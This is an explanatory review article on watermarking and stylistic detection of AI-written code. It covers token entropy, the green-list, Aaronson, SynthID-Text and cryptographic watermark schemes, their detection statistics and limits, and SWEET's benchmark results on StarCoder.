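# Watermarks and stylistic signals for detecting AI-generated code

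## What marking and recognising AI-written code involves

AI-written code is code that a large language model has produced, in whole or in part. There are two ways to recognise it from the text alone. The company that runs the model can add a hidden pattern, called a watermark, either while the model writes or by altering the finished code under a secret rule. Anyone else can use a stylistic detector, a tool that looks for traits of style that models show even without a watermark. Watermarks work fairly well in ordinary prose, where a writer can nearly always swap one word for another. Code is harder to watermark because a hidden pattern requires text that can vary, and most of a program's text cannot vary without breaking the program.

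### Who wants to know, and why

Teachers want to know whether a student did the homework. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on watermarking code, also lists licensing disputes, vulnerable code and malware as concerns. It cites a class action against Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI over the alleged unlawful reproduction of source code. Knowing that a model wrote a passage would help a licence holder in such a dispute somewhat, but it would not settle whether the model had copied the passage.

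Security teams have a more practical reason to identify AI-written code, since a reviewer who knew where a file came from would have a better idea of what to look for. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) had AI assistants write new versions of 787,562 human-written functions from their descriptions. In Python and Java, automated security checks raised more alarms, and more severe ones, on the AI versions than on the human ones. In C, the AI versions had fewer of the serious memory errors.

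Researchers want to measure how far AI use has spread. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a stylistic classifier and ran it over functions from 80 million GitHub contributions. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions by US contributors at the end of 2024.

Most AI-written code is not labelled as such. Some coding tools sign their work in the notes that accompany each change (a commit). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) treats counts of these signatures as a lower bound, because inline suggestions leave no signature and developers who squash several commits into one erase any that exist. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), many coding agents are "silent" and change files under the developer's own name. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) searched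 GitHub for code by four AI tools and found 82,413 candidate files, all of which somebody had chosen to credit to a tool.

### Tokens and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next and a random number normally determines which one appears. A generation-time watermark changes this step. The software either uses a secret key to select a "green list" of tokens and raises their probability, or uses the key to generate the random number.

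The room for a watermark at a given step depends on how widely the model spreads probability across the possible next tokens. The usual measure is entropy in bits, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next token and the sum runs over all of them. Two equally likely options give 1 bit, and eight equally likely names for a variable give 3 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. If only one token is possible, the entropy is zero.

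Entropy is low at most tokens in code. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDec*, recorded DeepSeek-Coder's entropy at 2,889 ordinary steps in short Python programs and found a median of 0.03, with a quarter of the steps above 0.34. (They don't give the base of the logarithm; if it is natural, the figures in bits are 1.44 times as large.) *WaterMod* (2025) measured lower average entropy in answers to Python problems than in continuations of ordinary prose. In code that describes computer hardware, *EARL* (2025) found near-zero entropy at tokens such as `endmodule`, which only close a block, and higher entropy at words such as `if`, where the logic can branch.

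### Where a short function leaves freedom

The following Python function averages the numbers in a list that exceed some limit.

```python
def mean_above(values, limit):
    """Return the mean of the values above limit."""
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > limit:
            total += v
            count += 1
    return total / count
```

The names `total`, `count` and `v`, the wording of the description in triple quotes, and the number of blank lines are all arbitrary. The lines `total = 0` and `count = 0` can be swapped, since neither depends on the other, and so can the two lines that increase them. `count += 1` could be written as `count = count + 1`, or the whole loop could be replaced with a more compact construction that first collects the qualifying numbers and then averages them.

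Very little else can change. Python requires the word `def`, the colons and the brackets, and the indentation determines which lines belong to the loop. Changing `>` to `>=` gives a different answer whenever a value equals the limit, and changing `/` to `//` drops the fraction. The name `mean_above` can be changed freely only if no other file calls the function. Renaming `limit` can also break callers, because Python lets them write `limit=4`.

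A local name is a free choice only the first time it appears, because the program has to repeat it afterwards. If eight names would do equally well for the running total, the first appearance of `total` holds 3 bits and the two later appearances hold none. Eight equally good options for each of the three local names and an even chance on each of the two swaps would give 11 bits. A real model is much more likely to choose `total` and `count`, so the true figure is lower. The functions in these experiments are also short, with human solutions averaging 57 tokens in the three benchmarks that Lee and colleagues mainly used.

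Two measurements support the impression that most of the freedom in writing code lies in the choice of names. Lee and colleagues looked at which tokens in generated Python lie above an entropy threshold. As they raised the threshold, the share of names among those tokens rose from 26% to 63%, while the share of line breaks and indentation fell to almost zero. Improta and colleagues used a cruder statistical model that predicts each token from the few before it. Human Python measured about 5 bits per token, and about 0.95 after they replaced every name and literal value with a generic placeholder. A modern language model predicts code much better than this, so both figures overstate the freedom available, but the large drop still suggests that much of it lies in names and literals. Names are also among the easiest things in a program to change, which makes a durable watermark harder to achieve.

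High entropy can mean that several names would work equally well, but it can also mean that the model is uncertain whether the next line should start a loop or return a result. He and colleagues looked for the exact token at which failed solutions left the correct path. They found 46 such tokens, with a median entropy of 1.26, and 87% of them were at the start of a line. These tokens came from one fairly small model, so they are thin evidence for any exact figure. In one example, the task is to insert a separator between the numbers in a list. One continuation starts a loop that works, while the other starts with a special case for one-number lists and wrongly puts a separator after the only number. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this property token fragility, meaning that a few tokens determine whether a program works and averaging over the whole text hides them. A watermark that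 avoids low-entropy tokens will leave brackets and colons alone but can still affect some of these decisive tokens.

### Three senses of preserving function

Saying that a watermark preserves the function of code can mean that the code still passes its tests, that it behaves identically on every input, or that it is exactly the text somebody required. Most experiments check only whether the code passes its tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the widely used HumanEval benchmark, counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, and defends this choice by arguing that human developers judge code the same way.

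A rewritten function can pass the same tests as the original and still behave differently. If the only test of `mean_above` checks that the numbers 3, 5 and 10 with a limit of 4 give 7.5, a new version that returns 0 when no number exceeds the limit will pass. The original stops with a division error in that case, so a program that relied on the error will now carry on with a false average.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often a model changes what a program does when rewriting it. They asked six models to simplify or speed up existing Python programs without changing their behaviour, then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19–35% of the rewrites gave a different output on at least one input. Of the 933 rewrites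 that differed, 202 passed all the tests that came with the benchmark. The six include older models such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o, and newer ones may well break fewer programs, but the tests have the same gaps whichever model wrote the code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) had already added many more tests to HumanEval and found wrong programs that had passed the original ones. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some patches to real software projects passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' own fixes.

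Testing more inputs also cannot fully establish that two programs behave the same. A single mismatch proves that they differ, but a finite run without one provides only what *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) calls evidence of tested behaviour. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Behaviour also needs a careful definition. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) counts whatever other code can observe, including errors. In one of its examples, a tool moves a few lines of Java into a separate method. The new version reads an array element before entering that method, and a program that used to print "ok" now crashes. The compact version of `mean_above` can also return an average with different last digits, because Python's built-in `sum` has added floating-point numbers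 more accurately than a plain loop since version 3.12.

Code can behave identically and still not have the required text. Renaming `v` to `x` doesn't change what the function computes, but a maintainer who asked only for `>` to become `>=` now has several altered lines to review, and any check that compares the file with a stored copy fails. Sometimes the requirement appears only in the tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced particular implementation details and rejected working code. In one example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` and fail if no function has that name. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had struggled with.

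### What a result means

Only someone with the key, or with access to a service run by the key's holder, can test for a typical watermark. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) reported in November that most people still could not test for Anthropic's mark. Keeping the key secret makes it harder for outsiders to forge a mark. But it also means that auditors have to take the provider's word for the result, as Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*. Some researchers are working on marks that third parties can verify themselves.

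A positive watermark test means that the text matches the key's pattern more closely than chance would plausibly explain, so a model using that key probably helped produce it. The test does not distinguish writing from heavy editing, as Anthropic acknowledges. A negative result is much less informative. A person or another company's model may have written the code, or, as is always possible with code, a model using the key may have written a passage too short or too rigid to carry a detectable watermark.

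Stylistic detectors need no key, and anyone with enough samples of AI-written and human code can train one. A positive result means that the code resembles the AI-written samples more than the human ones, so a detector can flag a person's plain, conventional code. It may also miss code from a newer model, or from one instructed to imitate the project's existing style. The stylistic difference does seem to be real. In all three languages that Improta and colleagues studied, the code of different AI models was statistically closer to other AI code than to human code. But these are averages over hundreds of thousands of functions, and they give little indication of how confidently anyone can judge a single one.

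The designer of a watermark can calculate its false-alarm rate, meaning how often unmarked text would match by chance, because the key is chosen at random. Repeated passages make this calculation less reliable. For a stylistic detector, developers can only estimate the rate by testing it on human-written code, and the estimate may not hold for code that differs from the test sample.

### How researchers keep score

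The true positive rate is the share of AI-written samples that a test correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written samples that it wrongly flags. A teacher can't work out from these rates alone how likely it is that a flagged student cheated, because that also depends on how common AI-written work is. In an example from Phan and colleagues, one in a thousand documents carries a watermark, and a test catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million documents, it flags 900 correctly and 999 wrongly, so fewer than half of the flagged documents carry the watermark.

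Someone estimating only the overall share of AI-written code can tolerate much higher error rates than a teacher judging an individual student. If the rates are known and stable, they can correct the overall estimate, which a teacher can't do for a single student's result. The corrected share is (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Most tests produce a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a sample is flagged. Lowering the cut-off catches more AI-written code but also flags more human-written code. AUROC summarises performance over all possible cut-offs as the probability that a randomly chosen AI-written sample scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Daniotti and colleagues' classifier reached 0.964. A test with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly at the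 cut-offs people would use in practice. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, one watermark had an AUROC of 0.82 but caught only 40% of the generated programs when the researchers held false positives below 5%.

The standard measure of the damage a watermark does to code is pass@1, the share of programming problems for which a single generated solution passes all the tests. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k solutions passes. If a model writes n solutions to a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = 1 this reduces to c/n, so 13 passes in 40 attempts give 32.5%. Researchers then average the estimates over all the problems. The strictness of the score depends on the tests. HumanEval+, the enlarged version of HumanEval, has roughly 764 additional tests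 per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). Because pass@1 is an average, it can stay level even when a watermark changes the behaviour of many solutions, breaking some and happening to repair others.

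## What theory says about how much of a mark code can carry

The strength of a generation-time watermark depends on how many of a program's tokens have plausible alternatives and how plausible those alternatives are. The easiest scheme to analyse is the green list, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

### How the green list works

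The probabilities of the possible next tokens come from scores known as logits, through the formula p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_i), where l_k is the logit of token k. The watermark changes the logits before the software picks a token:

1. The software hashes the preceding token, or the preceding few, together with the secret key. (A hash turns an input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.)
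2. That number seeds a random generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list with a share γ of the tokens and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed bias δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It calculates the probabilities from the new logits and picks a token as usual.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists for a finished text, because each list depends only on the tokens just before it. The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. If G of the N tokens are green, the score is

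z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1−γ))

Unmarked text should have about γN green tokens, and the denominator of z is the standard deviation of that count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which happens by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts. A company that tested a million unmarked functions would wrongly flag about 30 of them.

A stricter version of the scheme bans red tokens altogether, so the model can't write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" is red. A modest δ mostly avoids this, because a token with nearly all the probability keeps most of it. One of the paper's two examples of text that is hard to watermark is a line of C, `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`, whose first few tokens largely determine the rest. A person and a model would probably both write it this way, so the line is weak evidence of who wrote it.

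### What the bias does to a program

Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one has 0.01. If the right token is red and the wrong one green, a bias of δ = 2 multiplies the wrong token's weight by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.01 × 7.4 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 7.4), or about 7%. If the colours are swapped, the wrong token's probability falls to 0.14%, and if both tokens have the same colour, it stays at 1%. With γ = 0.5, the average over all colourings is 2.3%, so the bias more than doubles the risk of an error.

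The same calculation for other starting points gives the following figures, assuming only two candidate tokens:

| Chance of the wrong token without a watermark | Right token red, wrong token green | Average over all colourings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 2.3% |
| 15% | 57% | 22% |
| 40% | 83% | 43% |

These risks compound over a function. If 20 of its tokens each have a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the function is correct 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the time. At 2.3% per token, this falls to about 63%. The example is somewhat pessimistic, since the risk for many brackets and keywords is far below 1%. Together, 57 tokens with a 0.01% risk each would lower the chance of a correct function by less than one percentage point.

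On average, the bias does the most damage where the model is fairly confident but not certain. Kirchenbauer and colleagues make the same point about text quality in general. The bias has no effect on a completely forced token and no average effect when all tokens are equally likely, but it does affect the cases in between. In code, those cases include some of the decisive tokens that He and colleagues found, where a higher error rate does more harm than a strange variable name.

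Many coding tools reduce randomness, and at the extreme the software always takes the most likely token. A bias of 2 then can't displace a token with 99% probability, because its logit exceeds that of a 1% rival by ln 99, or about 4.6. A green rival can displace the top choice only if it is at least 1/7.4 as likely. Nearly forced tokens therefore stay the same, but the colours now determine many of the choices between tokens of similar probability.

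### How many free tokens a short function needs

Take a function of 57 tokens, the average for human solutions in Lee and colleagues' main benchmarks, with γ = 0.5. Suppose that k of its tokens are free and all come out green, while the remaining 57 − k split evenly. The green count is then k + (57 − k)/2, which exceeds the expected 28.5 by k/2. Dividing by the standard deviation, √57/2, gives

z = k/√57

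Reaching z = 4 takes 31 free tokens, more than half the function. The forced tokens carry no signal but still add noise. If the detector could count only the free tokens, N would equal k and the score would be √k, so 16 free tokens would be enough.

Both figures are optimistic, because a free token doesn't always come out green. If a very large number of tokens are equally likely, δ = 2 makes 88% of the choices green. The average score then reaches 4 with 40 free tokens if the detector counts every token, or with 28 if it counts only the free ones. If each free token is an even choice between just two options, both options are red a quarter of the time, and only 69% of the choices are green. A 57-token function then can't reach an average score of 4 even if every token is free. Reaching it would take 111 free tokens, with the detector counting only those.

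Apart from its description, the `mean_above` function had five free choices: three local names and two swaps. Even if all five were green and the detector counted nothing else, this would be weak evidence, because five unmarked tokens are all green by chance one time in 32. A longer description or a few comments would help a lot, since they are ordinary prose.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove that the guaranteed minimum for the expected number of green tokens rises with the model's freedom to choose among tokens. They measure this freedom with spike entropy, S = Σ p_k / (1 + c·p_k), where c depends on γ and δ. The expected number of green tokens among N tokens is at least N × S × γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ). For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a completely forced token has S = 0.568. If every token is forced, the bound is half the tokens, the same share expected in unmarked text.

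In their experiment, a small language model continued news articles for 200 tokens. The average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the theorem predicts at least 142 green tokens. The observed average was 159.5, and 98.4% of the texts passed the threshold. The misses were mostly low-entropy texts, such as near copies of memorised articles and strings of dates and times. After excluding the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy, the researchers detected all the rest. Much code resembles the texts they missed because it contains memorised idioms and fixed templates.

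Repetition can also cause false alarms. If the green list depends on one preceding token and the dot after `self` happens to be green, a human-written Python file that contains `self.` a hundred times gets a hundred green tokens from one random assignment. The usual remedy is to count each repeated sequence only once. This limits false alarms and often removes low-entropy tokens, but it can leave a long file with far fewer usable tokens than its length suggests.

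### How a detector can find the free tokens

Identifying the free tokens is worthwhile because of the gap between 31 tokens and 16, and the detector doesn't have to do it perfectly. If it counts n tokens, of which k are free and green and half of the rest are green, the score is z = k/√n. Twenty free green tokens among 25 counted would give z = 4.

A detector can run the language model over the finished code and recompute the entropy at each position, as SWEET, the scheme in Lee and colleagues' paper, does. One of the comparison methods in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) similarly recomputes the model's probabilities to work out how strongly the generator marked each token. Recomputing these values makes detection slower and requires access to a suitable model.

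The detector usually also lacks the prompt, and without it the entropy of a response is generally impossible to compute (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023, *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*). Suppose the prompt contains an existing file and asks for a small change. The model is nearly certain to copy the old variable names, but a detector with only the new file may treat them as free choices. It would then count many tokens that carried little or no signal.

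Another way is to estimate the freedom in each token choice from the text alone. The main method in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* does this from the parts of speech of the surrounding words, so the detector can follow the same schedule as the generator without running a model. STONE, a scheme for code, instead leaves syntax tokens such as keywords and operators unmarked. Rules like these need little computation but are crude. For example, a name the program has already used isn't a keyword, but it may be just as forced.

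If the detector guesses poorly which tokens were free, the signal is weaker. False alarms shouldn't increase, as long as the choice of tokens doesn't depend on the key, because each chosen token in unmarked text is still green with probability γ.

### Aaronson's keyed choice

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) describes the other family of schemes as leaving the probabilities alone and changing only the randomness used to pick a token. This approach goes back to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on it at OpenAI in 2022. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he explained it with a case in which several tokens are equally likely. The software uses the key and the recent text to compute a number for each token, then picks the token with the highest number. The choice looks random to anyone without the key.

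When the probabilities differ, the software gives each token i a keyed number r_i between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the token's probability. Averaged over keys, this selects each token with exactly its original probability, because −ln(r_i)/p_i behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p_i. The largest r_i^(1/p_i) corresponds to the shortest wait, and event i occurs first with probability p_i. A wrong token with a 1% chance of being picked therefore keeps that chance, so the watermark adds no errors on average.

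The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). An unmarked token contributes 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. When the software chooses among eight equally likely tokens, the average is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, or 2.72. An even choice between two gives 1.5, and a forced token gives 1, the same as unmarked text. In the 99-to-1 case the average is about 1.05. That token adds almost no errors and almost no signal because the software nearly always picks the token it would have picked without the watermark.

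On this scale, the three names and two swaps in `mean_above` raise the expected total by about 6.2. The random variation over 57 tokens is about 7.5, so the increase is too small to distinguish from chance. Even if a detector could isolate the five free choices, unmarked code would match their expected score about 1.4% of the time. That rate is lower than the green list's, but still far too high to support an accusation.

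Length can compensate for low entropy, but only slowly. The signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the noise grows with the square root of that number. If the average signal per token halves, the text must be about four times as long for the same confidence. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens of GPT's output were enough for a reasonable signal. Code with a third of the signal per token would need nine times as many, which is a fairly long source file.

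### The SynthID-Text tournament

SynthID-Text is Google DeepMind's version of the idea, and Anthropic has based Claude's watermark on it. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a knockout tournament among candidate tokens. With three rounds it works as follows:

1. The software hashes the last four tokens with the key to produce a seed.
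2. It draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities. The same token can appear several times.
3. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for the first round. The software pairs the candidates at random, and the higher score wins each pair. A coin flip settles ties.
4. The four winners meet in a second round with fresh scores, and the last two in a third. The final winner becomes the next token.

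The detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them over all rounds. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and watermarked text somewhat more.

The tournament preserves the model's probabilities because each match has only two competitors, both ordinary draws from the model. Averaged over all possible seeds, each is equally likely to win, so the winner is also an ordinary draw. The same argument applies to every later round. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the formal result for any number of rounds.

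The argument fails with three competitors. If two of them are copies of the same common token and the third is a rarer one, an unbiased draw would pick the common token two-thirds of the time. But both copies share a single score, so the common token wins only 58% of the time. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as a setting that strengthens the signal but lowers quality somewhat.

If the right token has a probability of 0.99, all eight candidates are identical about 92% of the time, and the scores then cannot affect the result. The first round raises the expected score by a quarter of the probability that two draws differ. The increase is 0.22 with eight equally likely tokens, 0.125 with two, and 0.005 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

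Each extra round strengthens the signal, but by less than the one before, because earlier rounds have used up some of the entropy. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that the expected signal per round must fall in all existing distortion-free schemes that stack rounds like this, so no number of rounds can produce a strong signal from a forced token.

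The room for a watermark may also be shrinking. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. If the software always takes the most likely token, a distortion-free watermark has no randomness to replace and leaves no signal. The green list can still leave one by changing which token is most likely.

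### What a fixed key does to repeated samples

"No distortion" means that the watermark preserves the model's token probabilities on average over keys, but a provider normally keeps one key for some time. Under Aaronson's scheme, the same key, recent text and probabilities always lead to the same token, so the choice for a given prompt and key is deterministic, as *MirrorMark* (2026) points out. If the model has a 1% chance of choosing a wrong token at some point in the code, about one key in 100 will produce that error every time, and the other keys will never produce it.

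This matters to programmers who ask for several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Ten independent attempts produce at least one working solution 99.9% of the time. If all ten use the same prompt and key under Aaronson's scheme, they are identical, and the chance is still 50%. The average pass@1 over many keys and problems wouldn't change, so an experiment that measures only pass@1 would miss the loss.

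SynthID-Text keeps some randomness because it draws its candidates afresh each time, and *MirrorMark* says this makes its output more varied. With many rounds, though, little variety remains at any one choice. When two tokens are equally likely, two runs without a watermark differ at that point half the time, but two watermarked runs with the same seed differ at most about 11% of the time after 30 rounds of the tournament. This follows from the rules, because each round either leaves the odds unchanged or shifts them towards the token with the higher score, and the shifts accumulate. The effect is strongest near the start of a response, where repeated runs share the same recent text. Once two runs have diverged, their seeds usually differ too.

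Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their standard setting reduces the variety between responses. They skip the watermark whenever the same four-token context has already occurred in the response, which stops the key from repeatedly biasing the text in the same way. The software can also store contexts from earlier responses, which restores more variety but weakens detection and takes more computation. Code is full of repeated short sequences, so even the standard rule probably leaves many tokens in code unmarked.

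### When nobody without the key can notice

Christ and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it chooses the prompts and sends as many as it has time for. The definition covers repeated samples under one key, where the simpler schemes fail. It also rules out any loss of quality a user could measure, including a lower pass rate on code.

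Their construction treats each token as a string of bits, about 17 for a vocabulary the size of GPT-4's. The software first generates text with ordinary randomness and tracks how improbable it is. Once the text is improbable enough to be effectively unique, it serves as a seed for keyed choices in the rest of the response. A second response to the same prompt will almost certainly start differently and so get a different seed. The detector has no record of where the seed ends, so it tries every possible starting passage.

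Surprise here means empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the response the model produced. An average over possible responses would be misleading, because a model that nearly always gives one fixed answer, and very occasionally a huge random one, has high average entropy even though almost none of its answers can carry a mark.

Christ and colleagues prove that such a watermark exists for any model, with a negligible rate of false alarms. The detector finds it whenever the response has empirical entropy of at least a constant times λ√L, where L is the response's length in bits and λ is a security parameter that sets how small the chance of failure must be. They assume only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography already depends on this assumption.

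The √L arises for the same reason as the √57 in the green-list calculation. On average, watermarking raises the detector's score by ln 2 times the entropy, while the noise grows with the square root of the length. The required entropy per token therefore falls as the text gets longer, so in principle even a program with very little entropy per token can carry a detectable mark if it is long enough.

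The theorem guarantees nothing for short functions. The constant in the proof is 4/ln 2, or about 5.8. Keeping the proof's bound on false alarms below 3 in 100,000 for a 57-token function requires λ = 78, and the function would then need about 14,000 bits of entropy. Even 57 tokens picked uniformly at random from GPT-4's vocabulary have fewer than 1,000. The constants in such proofs are usually loose, so a practical version might do much better. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) noted that the scheme had not yet been validated experimentally and that slow generation might make it hard to use.

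Christ and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any watermarking scheme. If a scheme with few false alarms regularly marks responses with t bits of entropy or less, an outsider can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t. There are at most 2^t such responses, so the outsider can send the same prompt many times to the marked and unmarked models and compare how often each response appears. This is easy for a one-line function with eight plausible versions. A provider can mark such short answers, but can't hide the watermark from anyone who can sample the unmarked model.

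### Marks for low-entropy output

Christ and colleagues' scheme handles very low entropy only if a large enough block of the text stays unchanged, a condition that edited code may not meet. Later schemes tolerate scattered changes. They rely on a tool introduced in Christ and Gunn's *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), a sequence of bits that looks random without the key but that a key holder can recognise even after many bits have flipped. But with a large vocabulary, these schemes needed either a lot of entropy per token or extra assumptions about how the model distributes its choices.

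In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) reduce the requirement to a constant fraction of tokens with a single bit of empirical entropy each, within a long enough stretch of text. The remaining tokens can be completely forced. Their method resembles one round of the SynthID-Text tournament:

1. The software generates a fresh sequence of random-looking bits for each block of text, one bit per token.
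2. A secret hash function assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, and stays the same throughout the block.
3. At each step, the software draws two candidates from the model. If their hash values differ, it outputs the one that matches the next bit in the sequence. If the values are equal, it picks either candidate at random.

A token with at least one bit of empirical entropy had a probability of at most 1/2, so the two draws differ at least half the time. Different tokens have different hash values half the time, so the software can pick the token that matches the bit in at least a quarter of cases. In the rest, the token matches by chance half the time. The probability of a match is therefore at least 5/8, compared with 1/2 for a forced token.

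The entropy requirement is low, but the text has to be very long. If a tenth of a program's tokens have one bit of entropy, the overall match rate may be as low as 51.25%. Even a detector that already knew the intended bits would then need about 25,600 tokens to reach an average score of z = 4. If a quarter of the tokens had one bit of entropy, it would need about 4,100. The real detector has a harder task because it has to recognise the sequence without knowing it in advance.

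The main theorem guarantees that the mark survives random replacement of just under half the tokens, assuming that learning parity with noise is very hard. The task in this standard cryptography problem is to recover a secret from equations about odd and even sums when some of the answers are wrong.

Tolerating deletions requires further assumptions. One version of the result assumes "natural" prompts, for which the matching errors behave like independent coin flips. Mazor and colleagues consider this rather unrealistic, because it would require uncorrelated tokens with consistently high entropy. Another version tolerates arbitrary insertions and deletions but depends on a less established assumption. The share of edits it tolerates also shrinks roughly with the fourth power of the share of free tokens, so halving that share would cut the tolerated share of edits to about a sixteenth.

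### What the theorems leave open for real programs

Programmers often edit code systematically rather than replacing tokens at random. Renaming a variable changes every occurrence, and a formatter applies one set of layout rules to the whole file. Mazor and colleagues' model lets an adversary choose in advance what each token will be replaced with, but the positions of the replacements must be random. A rename can replace nearly all the free tokens in a function without changing the forced ones, which is close to the worst case for a watermark even if the rename affects only a small share of the text.

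The guarantees also concern probabilities over many outputs, not the single program a developer receives. A distortion-free watermark doesn't make the model's bugs more common on average, but it can change which program a particular request produces. The theorems don't guarantee that this program behaves the same as the one the developer would have received without the watermark.

How much entropy real code has under real prompts is an empirical question, and people who understand the mathematics still disagree about it. A reader of *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, VZ, doubted that code had enough. Aaronson replied there in August 2026 that most code should have plenty because of variable names, whitespace and the many ways to solve each small problem, such as `c=a+b` or `c=b+a`. VZ objected that models follow the conventions of the existing code, formatters remove any freedom in whitespace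 and brackets, and most projects use short names.

Both could be right about different programs. A model that writes a large new application from a brief description makes thousands of small choices, so even a weak signal per token can add up. But when a model adds 57 tokens to an established project, it may have only a handful of free choices, which by the calculations above would give any detector little evidence. VZ asked for experiments, which are the only way to find out how much freedom a given codebase leaves the model.

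## Benchmark experiments on marks placed in token choices

To test a generation-time watermark on code, researchers have a model solve programming problems with and without the mark. They run the solutions against unit tests, then check how well a detector separates the marked solutions from human-written ones. A stronger bias helps the detector but breaks more programs, so the pass rate should be interpreted alongside the detection rate.

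### SWEET marks only uncertain tokens

In one HumanEval problem, the correct word after `return` was `sum`. The plain green list happened to make `sum` red and `mean` green, so the model wrote `mean` and the program failed. Lee and colleagues designed SWEET to prevent such errors. Before each token, SWEET computes the entropy of the model's probabilities and applies the green-list bias only if the entropy exceeds a threshold. The detector counts only tokens whose entropy exceeds the same threshold.

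They tested it in 2023 on StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, using three Python benchmarks: HumanEval (164 problems), MBPP (500 short problems) and DS-1000 (1,000 data-science problems). The table shows the best pass@1 they found for each scheme with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

| Benchmark | Unmarked pass@1 | Green list pass@1 (AUROC) | SWEET pass@1 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% (0.904) | 32.6% (0.943) |
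| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% (0.930) | 33.2% (0.906) |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% (0.944) | 18.8% (0.924) |

On HumanEval, the green list reduced the number of working solutions by a quarter, while SWEET reduced it by about 2.5%. On DS-1000, the green list reduced it by two-thirds and SWEET by more than a quarter. Data-science code depends on the exact names of library functions, which may be why the losses were largest there. With false positives below 5%, SWEET at these settings detected 84% of the generated programs on HumanEval, 55% on MBPP and 65% on DS-1000. When the researchers allowed a loss of only about a tenth of pass@1 on DS-1000, SWEET detected 38% and the green list 15%. Detectors that need no watermark did little better than guessing on all three benchmarks.

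These results somewhat overstate SWEET's advantage. Lee and colleagues tried 15 combinations of γ and δ for the green list but 60 settings for SWEET, combining each pair with four entropy thresholds. They then chose the best settings using the same problems on which they reported results. The advantage is probably still real, since SWEET offered the better trade-off on all three benchmarks at every threshold they tried. Raising the threshold brought pass@1 steadily closer to the unmarked model's. Detection improved at first, then got worse because too few marked tokens remained.

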